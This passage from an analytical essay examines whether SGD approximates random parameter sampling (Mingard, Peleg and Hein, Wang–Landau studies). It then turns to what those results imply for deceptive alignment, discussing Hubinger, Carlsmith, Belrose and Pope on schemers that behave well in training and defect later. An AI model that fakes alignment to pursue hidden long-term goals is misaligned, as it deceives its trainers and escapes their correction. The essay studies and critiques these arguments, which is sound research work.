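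Mingard replied that he was using the Gaussian process only to measure volumes. He also argued that random sampling gives the same distribution over functions whether one samples every layer or fixes random early layers and samples only the last, so learning features could not improve a random sampler's inductive bias. In his view, features let a network express a complicated function with fewer parameters. A very wide network already has useful features among its random early neurons, but a narrow one must adjust those neurons. He gave the example of ResNet18, whose layers are at least 100 times narrower than its input, an ImageNet picture of roughly 200,000 numbers.

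The claim about fixed layers fails for networks of finite width. Suppose the early layers have two equally likely settings, A and B, and a random last layer fits the data with probability 1/10 given A and 1/1,000 given B. If we redraw the whole network until it fits, we get A about 99 percent of the time. If we fix the early layers first and redraw only the last layer, we get A half the time. Random sampling can therefore select useful early layers in a finite network, which can change which functions it finds.

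Interstice imagined a narrow network whose random early layers are not good enough for the task. One could fit the data by widening the network until adjusting the last layer is sufficient, by resampling all the layers until they fit, or by training with SGD. Interstice saw no reason for these three methods to have the same inductive bias. For example, SGD might develop a single neuron that detects cars, while a Gaussian process would combine a huge number of random features that together resemble a car detector on the training images. Interstice expected the combination to generalise worse, but admitted that this was somewhat conjectural.

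Interstice also cited Greg Yang's work showing that SGD can learn features even in infinitely wide networks if one scales the weights and learning rates appropriately. If random sampling can learn features only in finite networks, it probably does so by a different mechanism. Mingard answered that a Gaussian process describes only the network's outputs, not its weights, so the early layers of a very wide, randomly sampled network might still change without affecting the distribution of outputs. Interstice later found a paper that derived the distribution of the weights in the infinite-width limit and showed that it was unchanged in every layer except the last.

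This settled the infinite case in interstice's favour, but not the dispute about real networks. Another participant noted that practitioners were not using the scaling that Yang's result requires, and knew of no evidence that SGD consistently beats equivalent Gaussian processes by a wide margin across many tasks. Mingard called his view of features a conjecture, and said he would accept it only after a rigorous comparison between finite networks trained with SGD and the same networks sampled at random.

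### Later tests with finite networks

Chiang and colleagues attempted such a comparison in 2023 by sampling networks directly, a method they called Guess and Check. They concluded that the guessed networks generalised much like those trained with SGD. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to a poor choice of initial weights.

They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks with SGD to distinguish handwritten zeros from sevens using 16 images, and found another 2,000 that fitted the same images by guessing weights at random. With initial weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guessing. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the error measure is close to zero once the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD then barely changes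 the weights. With a standard initialisation, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 percent. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling all the weights in a layer of these networks doesn't change their classifications.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. This is direct evidence of a useful bias in SGD, and it doesn't depend on a Gaussian process. Increasing width made SGD more accurate but generally didn't help guessing. Increasing depth made guessing less accurate and either harmed SGD or left it unchanged. However, the difficulty of guessing limited the experiments to two classes and at most 32 training images.

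*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* uses the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to examine larger training sets. The algorithm takes a random walk through the possible weights and keeps a penalty for each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination increases its penalty, which makes another visit less likely. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the researchers can use the penalties to estimate how much of parameter space each one occupies, and so find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training data. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to −1 or 1, and sorted images into ten classes.

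The table gives test accuracies for their basic network. Gradient descent here uses the whole training set at every step. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent, calculated from the accuracies.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
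| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The researchers conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the conflicting studies. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but partly because both methods approach 100 percent accuracy. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. For SGD with small batches, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4.

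The 2021 paper reports a similar trend for larger training sets. With 1,000 MNIST images, the Gaussian process had an error of 5.29 percent, and Adagrad, a variant of SGD, had an error of 2.68 percent. With 10,000 images, the errors were 1.61 and 1.14 percent. Mingard's main experiment therefore used an amount of data at which the two methods' errors were relatively close.

The 2026 paper also describes a study from the same year in which Yang and colleagues estimated volumes by simulating the parameters as if they were moving particles. In many of their models, the most common networks with low training error generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, but in one example this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

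Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network in which the learner represents a table of numbers as a product of smaller tables. They proved that random sampling generalises worse as the model gets wider, and that it can do worse than gradient descent. They also proved that random sampling generalises better as the model gets deeper, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image networks. In the binary networks of *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, greater width helped random sampling. So there is no general rule yet for how width and depth affect the comparison.

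Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), measure the volume of a neighbourhood around one set of trained weights. This could help with networks too large to train repeatedly, but a function may occupy many separate regions, so the volume of one neighbourhood may be only part of the function's total volume.

None of these experiments tests a large language model. The closest is the IMDb experiment, in which a small network assigned each review one of two labels. Scaling up the original method is difficult because doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed. The Wang–Landau method took 645 hours for one network with 600 training images. Language models also do not predict every word of their training text correctly, so a posterior that excludes any function with a training error would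 exclude the trained model. A comparable test would need a different definition of fitting the data and a way to estimate volumes in networks with billions of parameters.

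## What the results were taken to show about deceptive alignment

Alignment researchers used these results to argue about what goals a trained AI system would have, which none of the experiments measured. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, behaves as its trainers want during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. An aligned model behaves the same way because it has the goals its trainers intended. Both fit the training data equally well, so inductive bias determines which one training produces.

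In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk transcript, Hubinger (2022) explains this with an example from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. It could use either colour or shape without making mistakes. Swapping the colours afterwards always shows that the network has learned colour.

Wentworth drew a more general lesson from Mingard's work. An overparameterised system has many settings that perform equally well, and an optimiser must end up at one of them. Wentworth proposed a model he called "kind-of-silly", which treats optimisation as random sampling from the optimal settings, so that the final parameters follow the distribution P(θ | θ is optimal). He thought the Oxford group had shown that this was a good approximation even for real networks.

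If so, the chance that training produces a schemer is

V_schemer / (V_schemer + V_other)

where V_schemer is the volume of all parameter settings that do well in training and belong to schemers, and V_other is the volume of all the other settings that do well. Nobody has measured either volume for a model capable of scheming, so people have had to compare them indirectly.

### Whether the path of training matters

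Hubinger divides his argument into two cases according to path dependence, which is how much the trained model depends on the course training took. Similar training runs can produce very different models when path dependence is high, but they all converge on essentially the same simple solution when it is low.

He cited as evidence for high path dependence that copies of the language model BERT generalised very differently after researchers fine-tuned them on the same data. His evidence for low path dependence included Mingard's work and grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic does badly for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm. He took Mingard's results to mean that the random initialisation and the parameter-function map explain most of the inductive bias. He leaned "a little bit towards low path dependence" but considered both cases plausible.

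Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, objects that "path dependence" combines several questions: whether the result would change with a different random initialisation, with a slightly different training procedure, or if SGD could jump straight to a finished model instead of building it in small steps. Working in small steps probably does affect what evolution produces, which may be why animals don't have wheels. Mingard's results bear on whether the same is true of SGD. If SGD resembles random sampling, its small steps don't matter.

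Carlsmith points out that the BERT results are compatible with Mingard's, because random sampling can give a different model each time. Conversely, grokking could happen even if Mingard were wrong, because the algorithm a network ends up with might depend on the order in which training built its parts.

Mingard's data support this objection. On MNIST, a few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the training runs, so the runs did not all converge on one solution. If schemers made up 30 percent of the successful volume, random sampling would produce a schemer in 30 percent of runs, and the result of one run would be little help in predicting the next.

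Carlsmith treats Mingard's results as "weak evidence" that building a model in small steps doesn't matter. He guesses that it does matter, and that it makes scheming more likely, because a model could acquire a suitable goal early and then keep it. Better evidence for Mingard's claim should therefore make Carlsmith less worried about scheming. It would make little difference to Hubinger, who expects deception in both of the cases he considers.

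### Hubinger's two cases

Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough that a model must fully understand what its trainers want to do well. He compares three kinds of model, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, about people who follow the Bible. An internally aligned model is like Jesus Christ, who follows it because he already has God's values. A corrigibly aligned model is like Martin Luther, who wants to find out what it says and do that. A deceptively aligned model is like Blaise Pascal, who has other interests but follows it to avoid hell.

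For high path dependence, he asks how many changes each kind of model needs and how much each change improves performance. Training starts with a model that follows rough proxies for the intended goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a model may learn to move right because the coin it should collect is always on the right.

To produce an internally aligned model, training must perfect these proxies before the model understands that it is being trained. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely for a complex goal. Improving the proxies and learning about the world both have diminishing returns, so he expects training to do both together rather than perfect the proxies first. A corrigibly aligned model instead needs a pointer to its own understanding of what the trainers want. He considers this more likely but still difficult, since many pointers are slightly wrong, as when a duckling follows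 the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother.

One simple change is enough to make a model deceptively aligned: turning its existing proxies into long-term goals. A model whose goal is to get coins far into the future, and which understands training, has a reason to do whatever the trainers reward until it can safely stop. It immediately performs as well as its understanding allows. Its goals no longer affect its performance, so training does little to correct them.

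In the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. He measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm a model runs. He imagines a model as a store of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure, and a goal. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned, and deceptive models need roughly the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in the length of their goals. An internally aligned model must specify the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one must specify a correct pointer to it, while a deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. Hubinger also makes the argument by counting the models of each type, which he names after Christ (internally aligned), Luther (corrigibly aligned), and Pascal (deceptive). He says there is one Christ, several Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals.

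A bias towards fast algorithms favours aligned models, because a deceptive model must first work out that it needs to pretend to be aligned to pursue its goal. But Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on such a bias. In one set of translation models, the smallest models that could fit the training data had the highest error on new data. He infers that simple algorithms do better on real data than fast ones, and expects better models to be more biased towards simplicity.

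Overall, he guesses that training favours deception by default in both cases, though he gives no probability. He expresses the size of the problem in bits. If aligned models are 10 bits behind, deceptive models are 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely, and he thinks a fairly modest intervention might close the gap. If aligned models are 10,000 bits behind, developers might have to change training fundamentally. He does not know which is closer to the truth.

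Mingard's results support only one part of this argument. They suggest that the function a network learns depends mostly on the volumes of different functions, rather than on the details of training. The claim that deceptive models have the larger volume rests instead on Hubinger's three-part picture of a model, and he said that real models might not look like it.

### What a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith estimates about a 25 percent chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the model has coherent goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. He gives little independent weight to arguments from simplicity.

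Carlsmith describes three things "simplicity" can mean here. The first, Hubinger's sense, is the length of a program that does what the network does. The second is the number of parameters the network uses to do it. The third is just high prior probability, which he calls trivial because it makes "simpler models are more likely" true by definition.

Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways simplicity could influence training. A simpler model might earn more reward, for example because it has spare parameters for other tasks, or SGD might favour simplicity for its own sake. He finds the first more convincing. For the second, he cites Mingard's 2021 paper for the idea that SGD approximates Bayesian sampling, and the follow-up essay for evidence that the prior favours simple functions, but writes that he hasn't "investigated this in any depth". In a footnote, he suspects that the Levin bound is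 nearly vacuous because it seems to apply to any distribution over parameters. Shah had raised a similar objection. Carlsmith finds the measurements with Lempel-Ziv complexity more substantial.

Carlsmith then asks how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer needs to understand honesty too. The simpler goal can save only on the parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into its goal.

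If the model has 2^50 concepts, it can label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer whose goal had the shortest possible label would need about 50 fewer parameters than a model whose goal had an average label. In a network with a trillion parameters, that difference is one twenty-billionth of the total.

A saving of 50 bits is negligible if the benefit of simplicity is that it frees parameters for other uses. It may matter if Mingard is right about the prior. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the simpler model is 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable, regardless of the size of the whole network.

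The same arithmetic can favour aligned models. Carlsmith notes that a schemer may need extra parameters for its extra reasoning, such as deciding when to defect. If this took 100 bits and its simpler goal saved 50, the schemer would be about 10^15 times less probable than the aligned model. We can't determine which model has the larger volume from such rough estimates, because a small error in either number changes the answer.

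Carlsmith also points out that, oddly, if training strongly favours simple goals and the path training takes doesn't matter, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that were maximising hydrogen, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal instead. He is sceptical of this prediction, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path.

### Counting functions or parameter settings

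Hubinger's count of Pascals is a counting argument. Carlsmith gives a strict version of the argument: many goals would lead a model to scheme, whereas only a few would make other kinds of model perform well, so SGD will probably select a schemer. He doesn't endorse this version, because SGD may favour one kind of model over another, just as Bob will eat Mexican food if he prefers it, even in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, which is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously.

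In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions. They parody the reasoning by arguing that networks should always overfit, because far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data. They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit all the examples. Almost none of these get even half of the remaining sums right, but the trained network generalised.

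The parody has the same form as the puzzle Skalse used to introduce Mingard's work, and Mingard's explanation of the puzzle also shows what is wrong with the parody. Functions do not have equal volumes, so the number of functions of a given kind doesn't determine how likely that kind is. Suppose that 1,000 schemer functions each have a volume of 10^-9 and one aligned function has a volume of 10^-5. Schemers outnumber the aligned function 1,000 to 1, but the aligned function is ten times as likely as all of them together. With different volumes, schemers could be favored by far more than 1,000 to 1.

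Hubinger replied that one should count the ways of implementing functions, such as programs or parameter settings, and that he had never intended to count the functions themselves. He gave the example of fitting points on a straight line. Many programs compute the same line, though there may seem to be only one way to learn it and many ways to memorise the points. Suppose that programs are 100 bits long, the line takes 20 bits and memorising the points takes 60. The unused bits can have any value, so 2^80 programs compute the line and only 2^40 memorise the points.

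This is a good answer to the parody, although Hubinger had not always distinguished the two kinds of count. Someone once asked him whether "model space" meant behaviour or parameters, and he answered that the mapping between them was not quite one to one but "pretty close". Mingard's explanation requires the mapping to be very far from one to one.

Counting parameter settings also removes the original reason to expect schemers. Belrose said she could at least see why someone might think there are more schemer functions, but that the claim that schemers have more parameter settings is empirical and could easily be false. She thought the argument should use the actual distribution from which training draws its initial parameters. This is Mingard's prior, though she wouldn't call the result a counting argument. She suggested that Hubinger make his case with the Gaussian process approximation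 that Mingard and colleagues had used. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of argument he liked, but that it was hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception.

Both sides therefore accepted that volume in parameter space was what mattered, but neither had an estimate of it. This also counts against Belrose and Pope's own conclusion that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify a number that low. They do offer some direct reasons for a low probability, including evidence that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices subtle signs that it can escape. But they state these reasons only briefly and don't estimate how much each should lower the probability.

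In a later comment on the 2024 essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, since a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value. He agreed that a randomly initialised network cannot scheme, but said this is irrelevant once we assume a very capable AI, because training must already have found the rare settings that can plan. Mingard's posterior works the same way, since the probability of a schemer depends on how common schemers are among the parameter settings that fit the training data, not among all settings.

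*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how we choose the chord. The post concludes that we cannot say what a random AI would want without knowing how it was selected, and that sorting complicated minds by their "goals" may distort the proportions further. Mingard's work offers an answer to the question of selection, because it specifies a distribution over parameters and tests whether SGD follows it, but it never sorts networks by their goals and so doesn't help with that distortion.

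### Why the experiments do not separate the two kinds of model

The design of Mingard's experiments limits what we can learn from them about deception. The researchers identified functions only by their outputs on test images from the same source as the training images. A scheming model and an aligned one would give the same outputs on such data, so they would count as the same function.

Suppose this shared function had a posterior probability of 0.3, and SGD found it in 30 percent of runs. Aligned models might make up 0.29 of the 0.3, or only 0.01. SGD might also divide its 30 percent between aligned models and schemers differently from random sampling, even though the totals match. The experimental results would be the same in every case. Hubinger says that Mingard compared the probabilities of particular final weights, which obscures this gap. If the match held for individual settings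 of the weights, it would also hold for schemers and aligned models separately.

The evidence for simplicity bias has a similar gap. Lempel-Ziv complexity measures patterns in a network's outputs, whereas Hubinger's argument is about the length of a goal inside the network. A schemer's outputs match an aligned model's except in the rare situations where it defects, and those exceptions can make its outputs more complex by the Lempel-Ziv measure. But a short program with a simple goal and a powerful planner might generate all of those outputs, in which case their Kolmogorov complexity would be low. Wentworth, however, expected networks to favour something narrower than Kolmogorov complexity, so having a short program might not make the schemer more likely.

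Carlsmith raises a related doubt in a footnote. A bias towards simple functions may help networks because real-world patterns tend to be simple. But the world has no true goals for a network to discover in the same way, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a bias towards simple goals.

Experiments can test which goal a model learns when the possible goals lead to different behaviour in training. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited a CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a model learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes. This suggests that training has a useful bias towards the intended rule. But a schemer would also collect the coin wherever it was during training, so the result doesn't show whether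 training would produce a schemer or an aligned model.

Researchers could make Mingard's method more relevant to deceptive alignment by training networks on data where two rules agree, such as Cotra's coloured shapes, and then grouping the networks by their outputs on objects where colour and shape conflict. This would show whether SGD still follows the prior when the training data fit both rules. The experiment would still test only simple rules in small networks, without planning or goals.
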